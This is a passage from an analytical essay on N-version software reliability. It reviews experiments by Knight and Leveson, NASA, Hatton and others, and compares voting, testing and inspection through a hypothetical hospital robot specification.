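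The missile problem contains many such "or" conditions. Bishop reports an analysis in which masking alone could raise the joint failure rate ten to a hundred times, and he thinks the problem may be close to a worst case. Masking could explain much, though not necessarily all, of the excess that Knight and Leveson found.

Masking matters much less when people compare drafts than when robots vote. Errors in a robot's rules for urgent orders stay hidden on any night without such orders. If three robots with different rules voted on what to do, two unrelated errors could surface together on a night when a doctor urgently orders an antibiotic, and the vote would fail. Someone reading the drafts side by side could spot both errors at any time, because the texts differ in both places. Joint failures from different faults are therefore evidence against voting but hardly any evidence against comparing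 drafts.

### The dispute over method

Avizienis denied that Knight and Leveson had tested N-version programming. He wrote in 1990 that they had documented neither rules of isolation nor a protocol for communicating with the programmers, and that their numbers measured only a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers". He considered numerical results premature while the method was still developing. With his former students Michael Lyu and Werner Schutz, he had also conjectured that rigorously applying his own method would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted.

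Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the procedure in his published papers. Their isolation rules were the same as UCLA's, some of their programmers lived 3,000 miles apart, and all the correlated failures involved programs from both universities. His programmers were also students. One of their participants had more than ten years of professional experience, but that person's program failed on some of the same inputs as the program of a student with none.

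The critics also called the task too small because its specification was six pages long, while UCLA's latest was 64. Knight and Leveson answered that UCLA's was longer because it prescribed algorithms, variables and data structures, which left the teams less room to differ. This is a good answer, since Avizienis himself wanted specifications to leave out instructions about how to solve the problem.

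They were less convincing on testing. When critics called 200 acceptance inputs inadequate, they replied that the acceptance test was only an artefact of the experiment and not part of software development, but their original paper had presented it as a realistic amount of validation for this type of software. More testing would have made the programs fail less often, so they might well have failed together less often too.

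Mark Joseph, another former student of Avizienis, objected that the experiment counted a vote as failed whenever a majority of programs were wrong, even if their wrong answers differed. Knight and Leveson pointed out that a system has also failed if it produces no answer when one is needed. Their point holds for an interceptor, which has to act, but not for a hospital comparing draft specifications.

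Knight and Leveson concluded only that independence did not hold for this one problem, and they did not know whether the result extended to others. They said that N-version programming might be less reliable than calculations based on independence predict, not that it doesn't work. They were right about that. A group led by Eckhardt, which included both Knight and Avizienis's former student John Kelly, reached the same conclusion with a different set of programs.

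The critics were right that the quality of the process matters. Bishop reports that in a later flight-control experiment by Lyu and He, 7 of 12 programs were free of known faults after one acceptance test and 11 of 12 after a second. This doesn't separate the effect of stricter isolation from that of more testing, which would also have improved a single program. Butler and Finelli also argue, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence at the extreme levels of reliability aviation needs.

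*Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have recently begun using language models to produce many versions of a program from one specification. Researchers repeated the missile experiment with coding agents in 2026.

### The NASA experiment and its gain from voting

*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) describes an experiment with a harder task, which NASA's Langley Research Center sponsored in 1985. Sixty programmers at four universities developed and certified twenty programs that estimate the acceleration of an aircraft or spacecraft from eight sensors and must keep working when some of the sensors fail. The researchers ran the programs on 920,746 inputs, and on some of them as many as eight programs failed together.

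Published figures for how much voting helped range from 4 to 330. In *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation*, Walker and Caglayan (1991) reported the number of inputs on which one, two, three or more programs failed, which can be used to find the source of most of the difference.

| Basis of the figure | Failure rate of one version | Failure rate of three that vote | Improvement ratio |
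|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop's review | not given | not given | about 4 |
| Walker and Caglayan's counts, Eckhardt and Lee's model | 0.0053 | 0.0011 | about 5 |
| Walker and Caglayan's counts, all possible groups of three | 0.0053 | 0.0004 | about 13 |
| Knight and Leveson's reply | 0.006 | 0.0002 | about 30 |
| Cai, Lyu and Vouk's later comparison | 0.069 | fitted bounds | 80 to 330 |

The ratios of 5 and 13 come from the same counts. The ratio of 13 comes from picking three of the twenty actual programs. The ratio of 5 is a forecast for new programs from Eckhardt and Lee's model, which treats the twenty as a sample from an unlimited supply of similar ones. If only one of the twenty failed on an input, the model assigns every new program a 5% chance of failing there, so two of them might fail together. More than a third of the voting failures in the model come from such inputs.

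Knight and Leveson's figure of 30 comes from single-digit rates in a NASA report that was then awaiting publication. The largest figures, 80 to 330, are in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* by Cai, Lyu and Vouk. They used a fitted model to get upper and lower bounds on joint failure, and compared these with a single-version failure rate of 0.069, which is thirteen times the rate in NASA's counts. With NASA's rate, the range falls to about 6 to 25, which fits the 13 well.

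All these averages depend heavily on two bad programs, which caused about 95% of the failures. One of them failed on more than 49,000 inputs because a variable had the wrong starting value. The result for a group of three depends greatly on whether it includes both programs. Bishop reports that 60% to 80% of the groups masked every failure, depending on the operating mode, while about a tenth reduced the failure rate by 20% or less.

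In the NASA programs, too, shared misconceptions explained only some joint failures. Walker and Caglayan traced the errors behind pairs of programs whose failures were correlated. In 14 pairs they found related misconceptions, such as assuming that a certain combination of sensor disagreements could never occur. In another 17 the errors were unrelated but affected overlapping sets of inputs. Conversely, two teams both forgot to reset an estimate after a system failure, but these errors never showed up on the same input.

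In 2002, 34 student teams in Hong Kong wrote programs for the same task from a later, corrected version of the specification. Cai and colleagues found that only four of the 34 programs failed in a test of 100,000 inputs, and that programs failed together on just 57 of those inputs. They credit the better specification, better training and a stricter process, but the experiment cannot separate their effects. They also report that three voting programs were 900 to 20,000 times as reliable as one, but they mistakenly counted each joint failure against only one group of three, when any two of the programs belong to 32 possible groups. Correcting this gives a ratio of about 460 from their raw counts, which is still very high.

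Some mistakes recurred across the 17 years. The programs were supposed to keep only twelve bits of each sensor reading, but 4 of the 34 Hong Kong teams and 11 of the 20 NASA teams left this step out. For NASA's programmers, this requirement was exactly as difficult as the ten hard ones in the hospital example. Testing before the final trial caught the omission, but the hospital has no such testing.

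### Experiments with more than one specification

Testing tends to miss errors that start in the specification. Bishop reports that in an early experiment with three programs for shutting down a reactor, 12 of 104 faults came from the specification. Acceptance testing removed 84 of the other 92 faults but only two of these 12. The NASA programs showed a similar pattern. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports 61 distinct faults in them, seven of which were shared. Five of the shared faults were trivial and easy to detect by proper testing. The two difficult ones both came from ambiguities in the specification.

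Having many teams read one specification is a kind of review. NASA's teams sent the coordinators an average of 150 questions each, according to Bishop, and each question could reveal an unclear or missing passage. Lyu and He's teams, who started with a better specification, averaged 11. Some of the benefit of N-version programming may therefore come from this careful reading, which an organisation could pay for without also paying for multiple programs. Bishop adds that such scrutiny will mostly uncover inconsistencies, ambiguities and omissions. Programmers have little reason to query a requirement that is clearly stated but wrong.

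In the early 1980s, John Kelly and Avizienis had 18 versions of an airport scheduler written from three specifications. One specification was in OBJ, a formal algebraic language; one was in PDL, a semi-formal language for describing program designs; and one was in English. Knight and Leveson report that the programs failed on an average of 27% of 100 inputs, and groups of three on an average of 20%. They caution that the inputs were not random and may have been chosen because they were difficult.

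However, this small improvement is only weak evidence of shared errors. If three programs each fail 27% of the time, independently, a majority vote among them still fails about 18% of the time, which is close to the observed 20%. Voting helped so little mainly because the programs were so unreliable on these inputs, and it would have helped little even if different specifications had made the errors completely independent. Kelly and Avizienis reported 21 related faults, so the programs certainly shared some errors, but the two failure rates alone are not enough to determine how much the choice of specifications affected those errors.

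A bigger problem for the hospital is that, as Knight and Leveson point out, the same person wrote all three specifications, so they were independent only in their notation. Avizienis likewise describes them as "derived together". If that person had forgotten what should happen when two flights need the same runway, all three would probably have had the same gap. Varying the notation could reduce misreadings, because a requirement that is ambiguous in English may be clear in algebra, but the experiment did not test whether several authors would notice different things.

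In the Project on Diverse Software (PODS), teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a program for a simple nuclear reactor protection system. The project used two specifications, which Avizienis describes as the products of two independent efforts. The programmers were experienced and worked under good quality control. Bishop reports that when the project compared the finished programs, it found no design faults. Every remaining fault came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements. Five of these faults each affected only one program, and two each affected two programs.

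A two-out-of-three vote would have masked the five faults found in only one program and could have failed on the two found in two programs. Comparing the programs could reveal all seven, because none of these faults was in all three. The counts also give a rough estimate of how often teams share errors that come from unclear requirements. The seven faults occurred nine times in all. For each occurrence, two other programs could have had the same fault, and in 4 of these 18 cases the other program did. So if one team made an error, another given team had about a 22% chance of making it too. Under the hospital's rule, a second author who shared errors at this rate would be about as good as a review that missed 22% of them, not counting the work of settling disagreements.

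Seven faults are very few, and the 22% is probably too low. The project found its faults by comparing the programs, which cannot reveal an error that all of them contain. Later work with new versions of the programs exposed one such fault in the supposedly perfect originals, caused by an incorrect acceptance test. Including it would raise the figure from 22% to 42%. The three teams also had only two specifications between them, so at least two teams presumably worked from the same one, and the figure doesn't isolate the effect of a second specification.

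PODS also produced a rare example of errors that offset each other. In a follow-up, Bishop and colleagues switched individual faults on and off in early versions of the programs and measured how often each pair of faults caused failures together. Some pairs did so far more often than chance would predict, mostly because of known problems in the requirements. Others never did, because one program always erred by producing a 1 and the other by producing a 0. The same could happen, by luck, with two drafts of the robot's specification. If one errs only by sending the robot in when it should stay out, and the other only by keeping it out when it should go in, they can never both be wrong about the same night.

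### When two specifications are not equivalent

After reviewing these experiments, Bishop thought that relatively formal notations had reduced faults from incomplete and ambiguous specifications. He had doubts about routinely writing several specifications, partly because it was unclear how well this prevented shared design faults, and partly because the specifications might not be equivalent.

The risk is serious when programs have to vote. Suppose one specification lets the robot enter a quiet ward for any medicine due within ten minutes, and another lets it enter only for medicine that a doctor has marked urgent. Two programs can each follow their own specification perfectly and still disagree about whether the robot may enter. The voting system would treat the outvoted program as faulty, and the winner would depend on how many teams had received each specification. Even an experimenter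 with a gold program would first have to decide which specification the gold program should follow.

One way to avoid this is to derive the specifications together, as Kelly and Avizienis did, but that gives up much of the independence that could make a second specification valuable. The mathematical proof of equivalence that Bishop had in mind has a similar drawback for the hospital. Provably equivalent specifications require exactly the same behaviour, so any wrong requirement in one is also in the other. Different notations may still help programmers avoid misreadings, but comparing the specifications later cannot reveal a mistake about what the system should do.

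A project can benefit more from a second specification if it lets the two differ at first and then checks whether they are equivalent. Knight and Leveson describe a project by Ramamoorthy and colleagues that did this for nuclear reactor safety systems. It had two independent specifications in a formal language, and mathematical techniques were used to check them for consistency. The differences exposed faults, which the researchers repaired before programming began.

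Of these designs, this one most resembles the hospital comparing its authors' drafts. It shows that comparing specifications can find real faults early, but not how many faults the two specifications shared. When the project later tested its two programs, it assumed their output was correct whenever they agreed, without checking it separately.

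## Hatton's case for several versions and the reply to it

The experiments with student teams measured how much voting helps, but hardly any of them tested what the same effort would have achieved if spent on one program. Les Hatton, of the British firm Oakwood Computing, tried to make that comparison from existing data. Aviation was divided on the issue at the time. Airbus flew with diverse versions of its flight-control software, while Boeing had decided against them for the 777. In *N-version design versus one good version*, Hatton (1997) concluded that several versions running in parallel are much more reliable than one version built with the best methods available, and that they are worth their cost in the long run, especially where failures are expensive.

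### The argument

Hatton's case has three premises:

1. Independently written versions do fail together, but voting still makes failures many times rarer.
2. The best known development methods improve a single version by a smaller factor.
3. The factor by which voting helps grows as the versions themselves get better, though more slowly than it would if they failed independently.

The first two premises imply that three ordinary versions beat one excellent version. The third implies that their advantage grows as the reliability target rises.

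Knight and Leveson's data show how strong the second premise has to be. Their average program failed about 19 times as often as their average voted group of three, so spending the budget for three programs on one is better only if it makes that program's failures more than 19 times rarer. That would be hard to achieve, since even Sha, who reached the opposite conclusion, used a formula in which tripling the effort only cuts a program's failure rate to a third. By that formula, three versions are a better use of the money whenever failures are rare and voting reduces them by a factor of more than 3.

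The second premise is harder to check than the first. According to Popov and colleagues, Hatton's model is based on fault density, the number of faults in a given amount of code, whereas the gain from voting is a ratio of failure rates. These measures can differ greatly, because a method that halves the number of faults might prevent nearly all failures if it removes the faults that cause most of them, or hardly any if it removes faults that would have caused a failure once in a thousand years.

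The premise also compares voting with the best methods known, whatever they cost. If those methods raise the price of a program by only half, an organisation could use them on one version and save the rest of the money, or use them to build three excellent versions.

### Removing the worst programs

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, challenged the third premise, which depends on how often a second version fails on an input that defeats the first. Suppose this happens 2% of the time. A vote among three versions fails when any of the three pairs fails together, so it fails about 6% as often as a single version, and the improvement ratio is about 17. Improving the versions raises this ratio only if they also share a smaller proportion of their failures.

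To imitate a better development process, they removed the worst of Knight and Leveson's 27 programs one at a time and recalculated the averages for the remaining programs and for all possible groups of three.

| Worst programs removed | Failures per million inputs, one program | Failures per million inputs, three that vote | Improvement ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 698 | 37 | 19 |
| 1 | 354 | 32 | 11 |
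| 4 | 191 | 26 | 7 |
| 5 | 157 | 12 | 14 |
| 9 | 70 | 1.5 | 47 |
| 12 | 31 | 1.3 | 25 |
| 15 | 17 | 0.18 | 92 |
| 16 | 12 | 0.22 | 54 |

One program caused about half of all the failures. It mostly failed alone, so voting had already masked most of its failures. Removing it halved the average program's failure rate but lowered the average group's by only 14%, so the ratio of the two rates fell from 19 to 11. The fifth removal doubled the ratio, because that program had been involved in more than half of the remaining voting failures.

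Littlewood and colleagues read the table as support for Hatton, since the ratio mostly rises as the programs get better. They also removed the best programs to imitate a worse process. The ratio was 15 with only the six flawless programs removed and fell to about 8 when nine programs were left, which also fits Hatton's premise.

The top of the range is sensitive to small changes in the data, though. With fifteen programs removed, the rate of 0.18 comes from four inputs on which two of the twelve remaining programs failed together. Three such inputs would have given a ratio of about 120, and five a ratio of about 73. Removing one more program leaves the same four joint failures but lowers the ratio to 54. Removing another leaves no joint failures, so there is no ratio to calculate.

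Removing bad programs is also different from paying for better work. Knight and Leveson could identify the worst programs only because they had a trusted program and a million test inputs. A team with more time or better methods would have written different programs, without some of the faults found among the 27 and perhaps with others. Dropping whole programs changes which authors are in the sample but leaves the faults in the remaining programs unchanged.

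### The NASA programs under six conditions

The NASA data gave the opposite result. The twenty programs ran under six conditions with different simulated sensor failures, and Littlewood and colleagues calculated the improvement ratio for each condition. The last column below adds a benchmark, the ratio for three versions that fail independently and all have the average failure rate.

| Failures per million inputs, one program | Failures per million inputs, three that vote | Improvement ratio | Ratio if failures were independent |
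|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 18 | 2.1 | 8,800 |
| 73 | 17 | 4.3 | 4,600 |
| 83 | 17 | 4.9 | 4,000 |
| 472 | 140 | 3.4 | 710 |
| 6,387 | 100 | 64 | 52 |
| 28,928 | 2,400 | 12 | 12 |

Voting helped most where single programs failed often, and it barely halved the failures where they failed least. The trend isn't perfectly regular, because voting reduced failures only by a factor of 12 under the condition that caused the most failures. But programs failed on almost 3% of inputs under that condition, and at that rate even independent versions would do no better.

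Voting achieved about as much as the benchmark in the two bottom rows but fell short by a factor of hundreds or thousands in the other four. The likely reason is that two bad programs caused most of the failures in this experiment. Where such programs fail alone, the other two members of a group outvote them and the ratio is high. In the three calmest conditions, voting had far fewer of these lone failures to remove, and groups of three failed 17 or 18 times per million inputs regardless of how often single programs failed. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) similarly notes that strong AI-written versions with highly correlated failures can be very reliable as a group and still gain little from voting.

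This is weak evidence about better programmers, however. The same twenty programs ran under all six conditions, so the table compares easy inputs with hard ones while the programmers' skill stays the same. Littlewood and colleagues accepted that neither experiment was designed for their question. They found some further support for the NASA trend in a simulation by Djambazov and Popov, in which failures became more dependent as the programs became more reliable. Their own preliminary modelling showed that dependence could either rise or fall, and they thought it very difficult, perhaps impossible, to predict which would happen in a given project.

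The hospital example shows how both can happen. Each author makes ten errors in a hundred requirements, about half of them on the ten hard ones. Suppose a training course halves the chance of error on every requirement. Alternatively, suppose a checklist prevents every error on the easy requirements and none on the hard ones.

| | Errors by one author | Errors after a vote among three | Errors after two authors compare drafts |
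|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 10 | 6.4 | 3.25 |
| With the training course | 5 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| With the checklist | 5.5 | 5.7 | 3.0 |

The course and the checklist help a single author almost equally. After the course, extra authors help more than before, as Hatton expected. After the checklist, a vote does slightly worse than one author, and comparing two drafts removes less than half of the errors instead of two thirds. So a hospital deciding whether to add authors as its first author improves needs to know which errors have gone. Ordinary checking tends to catch the easy errors first, which is a reason to expect extra authors to help less, but walking through a night shift with the nurses might remove mostly hard ones.

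The reply refutes Hatton's claim that the advantage of several versions must grow with the reliability target. It is much weaker against his claim that voting is a good buy for software of ordinary quality. Even at the lowest ratio in the NASA data, it is unclear whether spending the money for two more programs on a single program would have made it twice as good. Littlewood and colleagues concluded only that nobody could trust the suggestion that diversity is always more cost-effective.

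### Averages and missing prices

Hatton and his critics both worked with averages, which a few bad programs can dominate. Knight and Leveson's average program failed about 700 times in a million inputs, but more than half of the 27 programs failed fewer than 100 times. The average group of three, with 37 failures, looks much less impressive when compared with one of these more typical programs.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to voting, because a few bad groups dominate the average for groups too. Popov and colleagues examined all 162 pairs with one program from each university. In only 36 pairs did both programs ever fail on the same input. In another 54, both programs failed at least once but never on the same input. In the remaining 72, at least one program never failed.

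But Littlewood and colleagues pointed out in 2001 that some of the voted groups were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs. The average gain from voting is smaller for programs written by AI coding agents. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, which takes up Hatton's question, the average program failed only about three times as often as the average voted group of three.

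Neither side had data on cost. In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues wrote that too little had been published to show whether diverse systems in industry were more reliable than they would have been if the same effort had gone into other methods. The closest evidence they cited was an experiment by Anderson and colleagues, in which professionals built two versions to commercial standards. The second version took over whenever a check rejected the first one's result, which masked about 70% of the failures.

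If two versions cost twice as much as one, a single program with the doubled budget would have to fail about 3.3 times less often to match that result. By Sha's formula it would fail only half as often, and diminishing returns from testing could make the improvement even smaller. But some of the extra money could go into a better method instead of more testing, and nobody ran that experiment.

People who disagree about N-version programming are therefore often disagreeing about cost. Popov and colleagues quote a blog post, *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), as an example of the mistaken belief that Knight and Leveson proved diversity useless. But the post says that several versions bring some improvement, though too little to be cost-effective compared with other ways of tolerating faults. That could well be right for some projects, and the improvement ratios can't settle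 whether it is.

### Paying to avoid a very bad result

The group that answered Hatton later gave a different reason for buying a second version. In 2014, Popov, Strigini and two colleagues argued that the results of development vary widely and unpredictably, and that a buyer may care less about the average failure rate than about the chance of getting a bad system. An airline, for example, wants an aircraft that never has a catastrophic software failure during its service life, so halving the average number of such failures is little use if the aircraft still has one.

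The benefit of diversity depends heavily on how many inputs the buyer needs the system to handle without failing. In Knight and Leveson's data, a pair that fails only when both programs do is 64 times less likely than a single program to fail on one input. The pair is 50 times less likely to fail at least once over 100 inputs, and 10 times less likely over 10,000. Over an unlimited lifetime, the chance of ever failing is 78% for a single program and 22% for a pair, a factor of 3.5. The lifetime figures assume that programs with no failures in the experiment would never fail.

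These figures come from one experiment and might not apply to other projects, but Popov and colleagues also derived a guarantee that does not depend on experimental data. Such a pair cannot fail more often than the better of its two programs, so it misses a reliability target only if both programs miss it. If one development project in ten produces an unacceptable program, two separate projects produce an unacceptable pair at most one time in a hundred.

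The guarantee holds even if the other program fails whenever the better one does. It does require the two projects to be independent in a weaker sense, where the quality of one program gives no information about the quality of the other. Knight and Leveson's result doesn't contradict this, because it concerns failures on particular inputs.

Voting among three versions gives less protection than a pair in which one good version is enough, because two of the three have to be good. For a 90% chance of a fault-free system, each version needs about a 68% chance of being fault-free in the pair, but about 80% in the vote.

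The hospital's equivalent of the pair is two authors who compare drafts. If people resolve every disagreement correctly, the result contains no more errors than the better draft. Suppose the first author gets 40 of the hundred requirements wrong and the second makes the usual ten errors. At most ten errors remain, and probably fewer. A review of the first draft that misses a quarter of its errors would also leave ten, and it would leave more if that draft were even worse.

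In practice, reviewers who found thirty errors in a hundred requirements would surely tell the hospital to start again with another author. A second author is therefore most useful when it protects against a bad draft that looks good, for instance one that reads smoothly but leaves out everything that happens at night.

The brief is again the weak point. Popov and colleagues find it believable that two projects are independent only for a given set of high-level requirements, which may be wrong. If the brief has a gap, both drafts are more likely to be bad, and the one-in-a-hundred calculation no longer applies.

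They also recommend assigning the authors different methods instead of letting them choose. Suppose one method produces an unacceptable draft 5% of the time and another 50% of the time, and authors who are free to choose pick the better method 70% of the time. The chance that both drafts are unacceptable is then about 3.4%. Assigning one method to each author lowers it to 2.5%, because they can no longer both pick the worse method. If the worse method failed less than about five times as often as the better one, free choice would be slightly safer. A hospital that already knew which method was better could have both authors use it and cut the risk to 0.25%, but it would give up the chance that different methods lead to different mistakes.

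## Experiments that set voting against testing and code reading

Hatton and his critics argued from experiments that measured voting alone. In a few other experiments, including Shimeall and Leveson's, researchers applied both voting and rival techniques to the same programs.

### Five techniques on eight programs

Shimeall and Leveson (1991), in *An empirical comparison of software fault tolerance and fault elimination*, compared five ways of detecting faults. They applied them to eight independently written versions of a program that simulates a battle:

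- Voting flags any version that the majority contradicts.
- Run-time assertions, or self-checks, are tests that a programmer builds into a program and that raise an alarm when a value looks wrong.
- Testing runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the output with the correct answer. Shimeall and Leveson chose inputs from what the program had to do, then added others based on the structure of the code.
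- Code reading by stepwise abstraction gives a reader the program without its comments. The reader works out what each small piece does, builds these up into a description of the whole, and compares that with the specification.
- Static data-flow analysis traces how values pass between variables without running the program. It can catch a variable that the program reads before setting.

According to Bishop, voting exposed 123 of 270 known faults, fewer than half, and none of the other four techniques exposed more. *An experiment in software fault elimination and fault tolerance*, the thesis on this work, reports that most of the faults were caught by only one technique.

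*An empirical evaluation of six methods to detect faults in software* (So, Cha and colleagues, 2002) later added a sixth technique on five of the eight programs: Fagan inspection, a group review in which each member has a set role. Voting again exposed the most faults, followed by testing, inspection, self-checks, code reading and data-flow analysis. Voting, testing and inspection mostly caught different types of fault. *What do we know about defect detection methods* (2006), a review of twelve studies, also suggests that inspection and testing may complement each other.

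For the hospital, this is a reason to doubt that either a second draft or a walk through the night shift could replace the other. The ranking doesn't show which to pay for first, because it counts faults but not the hours spent finding them. Shimeall and Leveson concentrated on which faults each technique caught and how much those sets overlapped. So and colleagues did compare effort, and it changed the ranking. Testing had caught more faults overall, but inspection caught far more for the effort spent.

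### Why voting does not replace testing

The thesis concludes that voting among untested programs may not improve the chance of a correct result enough for systems that need to be reliable. This conclusion contradicts Avizienis's 1984 suggestion that developers could save money by combining versions that had skipped the usual checks.

The saving is doubtful even in a simple calculation. Suppose three untested programs each fail on 40% of inputs, independently of one another. A majority vote among them still fails on about 35%. If testing first reduces each program's failure rate to 5%, the vote fails on only about 0.7%. Even a single tested program fails about a seventh as often as a vote among three untested ones.

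Voting exposed the most faults but did poorly as a safeguard. During development, it has to expose a fault only once for someone to repair it. In operation nobody repairs the fault, so the other versions have to outvote the faulty one every time it matters. If the hospital merged three rough drafts by majority and put the result straight into the robot, it would be using voting as a safeguard. It would do better to have each author check a draft against a few real nights first.

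### Self-checks and inspections of the missile programs

Leveson, Cha, Knight and Shimeall (1990) compared voting with self-checks on eight of the 27 missile programs from Knight and Leveson's experiment. They hired 24 graduate students for a week and assigned three to each program. The students studied the specification, read the code on their own, and added as many checks as they liked anywhere in the program.

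Voting and self-checks each exposed 18 of the 27 known faults, but not the same 18. Each technique therefore caught at most nine faults that the other missed. Bishop describes the alternatives to voting as more labour-intensive. If the students worked full weeks, the three assigned to a program spent about 120 hours on it. Writing one of these programs had taken about 48 hours on average, so two extra versions would have taken about 96 hours.

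In *An Empirical Study on Software Error Detection*, Lim and colleagues (1995) had three teams inspect four of the eight programs. Each team had two members, half the usual number, and none of them had seen the programs or their known faults before. The four programs have seventeen known faults, including one that the inspections uncovered.

| Technique | Faults found, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Voting, counting every pair or group of three | 11 |
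| Self-checks, counting all three students per program | 11 |
| Inspection, counting all three teams | 14 |
| Best inspection team | 13 |
| Middle inspection team | 8 |
| Weakest inspection team | 2 |

Inspection performed best, but results varied far more between teams than between techniques. The weakest team was two engineers with four years of industrial experience each, and the best was two graduate students, one of whom had never worked in industry. Longer inspections did not find significantly more faults, and So and colleagues thought the team's ability mattered most.

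A single review would have had a miss rate of 24%, 53% or 88%, depending on the team. Under the break-even rule for the hospital, when errors are rare, a second author whose errors had a correlation of 0.5 with the first author's would do much better than the weakest team, about as well as the middle one, and much worse than the best. Three small teams are too few to give a reliable range, but the differences between them show that using an average miss rate in that rule is risky.

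The fault that only the inspectors found had gone undetected in more than a million random tests. The program treated two coordinates as equal when they were only very close, then used the wrong one to calculate a slope. This gave a wrong answer only for very rare positions. A student in the earlier experiment had written a check that would have caught the fault, but no test input ever triggered it. The inspectors could find the fault without such an input because they were reading the code.

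The teams also missed faults that should have been easy to find. After finding a fault in one program, they missed one of the same kind in another program where the code looked different. Two of the teams also reported faults in three passages that were correct. Hospital reviewers could similarly spot a missing exception for urgent medicine under "entering wards" and miss the same gap under "using the lift at night".

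So and colleagues believed that inspection was more cost-effective than voting, but their data allowed a direct comparison only with self-checks, which took more hours per fault than inspection. They argued that a project has to pay for every version and for managing the teams, and that when versions disagree, people still have to work out which program is wrong and where. The hospital would also have to pay for extra versions. Locating the error should be much easier in a specification, though, because two conflicting sentences about sleeping patients show roughly where to look, whereas a wrong launch decision could come from anywhere in several hundred lines of code.

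### Putting real faults back into finished programs

Lyu, Huang and colleagues (2003), in *An Empirical Study on Testing and Fault Tolerance for Software Reliability Engineering*, studied testing and diversity together, using the Hong Kong student programs from 2002. They collected 426 faults that the teams behind 21 of the 34 programs had made and corrected during development. They put each fault back into the finished program, one at a time, and ran every faulty copy on 1,200 tests.

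Very few faults were identical. Lyu and colleagues counted two faults as the same only if they caused failures on exactly the same tests, with the same wrong outputs. By this standard, five faults appeared in more than one program, and only 7 of the 210 pairs of programs shared one. If one program had a particular fault, the chance that another given program had it too was about one in 600. Lyu and colleagues took this as support for using several versions.

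Most of these faults were easy to find, which weakens the evidence. An average test exposed 248 of the 426, and the first test exposed 174 of them. Ordinary testing would remove such faults from a single program with little effort. For the careful, experienced teams in PODS, the rough estimate was 22%. The two figures come from different tasks and counting methods, but they fit the idea that checking first removes the mistakes peculiar to one author and leaves more of the shared ones.

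The strict definition also leaves out some shared mistakes. Four of the 34 teams forgot to cut the sensor readings to twelve bits, but only one pair in the list of identical faults seems to match this omission. The other two teams may have been among the 13 whose programs Lyu and colleagues left out, or their outputs may have differed in some other detail. Such details would not matter to people comparing specifications. If two authors both forget the night exception, their drafts share that mistake, no matter how differently their other rules would make the robot behave.

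The results on testing may be more useful to the hospital. Lyu and colleagues wrote 90 new tests around the boundaries of what the programs had to handle, such as the largest permitted sensor values. On average, a new test exposed 183 faults and an original test exposed 248. Yet the new tests together exposed all 426 faults, and 42 of them were enough to do so. With duplicates removed, the original set needed 698 tests to expose them all. A test is valuable if it catches faults the others miss, even if it catches fewer overall. The hospital could apply this by asking about a patient who is just falling asleep or an order that arrives at the change of shift, instead of adding more ordinary nights.

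Lyu and colleagues concluded that testing and diversity complement each other, and left open how a project should divide its effort between them.

### Investigating disagreements instead of outvoting them

Back-to-back testing happens before release, so when the versions' outputs differ, people can find out why, fix whatever is wrong, and rerun the tests. Nobody has to work out the correct answer in advance, so the tests take less effort to design.

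Bishop reports detection rates from three experiments that compared versions in this way but used different rules for what counted as finding a fault.

| Programs | What counted as finding a fault | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat of PODS | Any disagreement, followed by an analysis of all three programs | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| Missile programs | A majority outvotes the faulty program | 18 of 27 (67%) |
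| Battle simulation | A majority outvotes the faulty program | 123 of 270 (46%) |

Under the majority rule, a fault can go undetected even when the three programs disagree. Two programs may share the fault and outvote the correct one, or all three may be wrong in different ways, leaving no majority. Analyzing all three programs can reveal the faults in both cases.

Bishop thinks this partly explains the gap. Another reason is that the PODS researchers tested again after each repair, which exposed faults that earlier faults had hidden. The hospital could also compare its drafts again after each revision. Once urgent medicine overrides sleep in all the drafts, another comparison might reveal different definitions of "urgent".

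The figure of 94% may be too low, because one of the two faults that the tests missed was a calculation error within the permitted tolerance, and the other may not have been a fault at all. It may also be too high, because the total would leave out any mistake present in every program, old and new. All 33 faults came to light through some kind of comparison, including those two, which the researchers found by comparing the new programs with the original PODS programs.

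The NASA programs show how much the rule for handling disagreements can matter when many programs share a mistake. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports that similar faults spanned as many as 14 of the 20 programs. Suppose all 14 gave the same wrong answers. In a random group of three, a majority vote would expose the fault only if exactly one program had it, which is true of 18% of groups. Investigating every disagreement would expose it in 66% of groups, because two faulty programs and one correct one also disagree. Neither approach would expose it in the remaining groups, nearly all of which consist of three faulty programs.

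The same calculation for the hospital's hundred requirements, 90 easy and 10 hard, gives these averages for three authors. It assumes that authors who get the same requirement wrong make the same mistake.

| | Easy requirements | Hard requirements | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one author is wrong | 12.8 | 9.1 | 21.9 |
| A vote goes against the error | 12.2 | 3.3 | 15.5 |
| The drafts disagree | 12.8 | 7.4 | 20.2 |

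A vote catches 71% of the errors and investigation can catch 92%, close to the 67% and 94% for the missile programs and PODS. The hospital's numbers are invented, so the match is not evidence for them, but it shows that the choice between voting and investigation could by itself produce a gap of about that size.

Nearly all of the gain comes from the hard requirements, where voting catches just over a third of the errors and investigating the differences catches about four fifths. The extra drafts cost the same either way, so they are much better value for a hospital that investigates the differences than for one that takes a majority vote.

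Investigation takes time. People would have to examine about 20 disagreements, and a vote would have settled more than 15 of those correctly without this work. If they chose the wrong draft in one disagreement out of ten, the final specification would contain about 3.7 errors instead of 1.7, still well below the 6.4 left by a vote. If they were wrong about 23% of the time, investigation would be no better than a vote. That could happen if the people settling the differences were managers who had never worked a night shift.

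## Experiments on reviewing a single requirements document

A hospital that pays for one draft instead of three relies on reviewers to find the author's errors. The earlier calculations assumed that a single reviewer finds about 35% of them. In experiments on requirements documents, three students working as a team together found about that share.

### How an inspection works and what it costs

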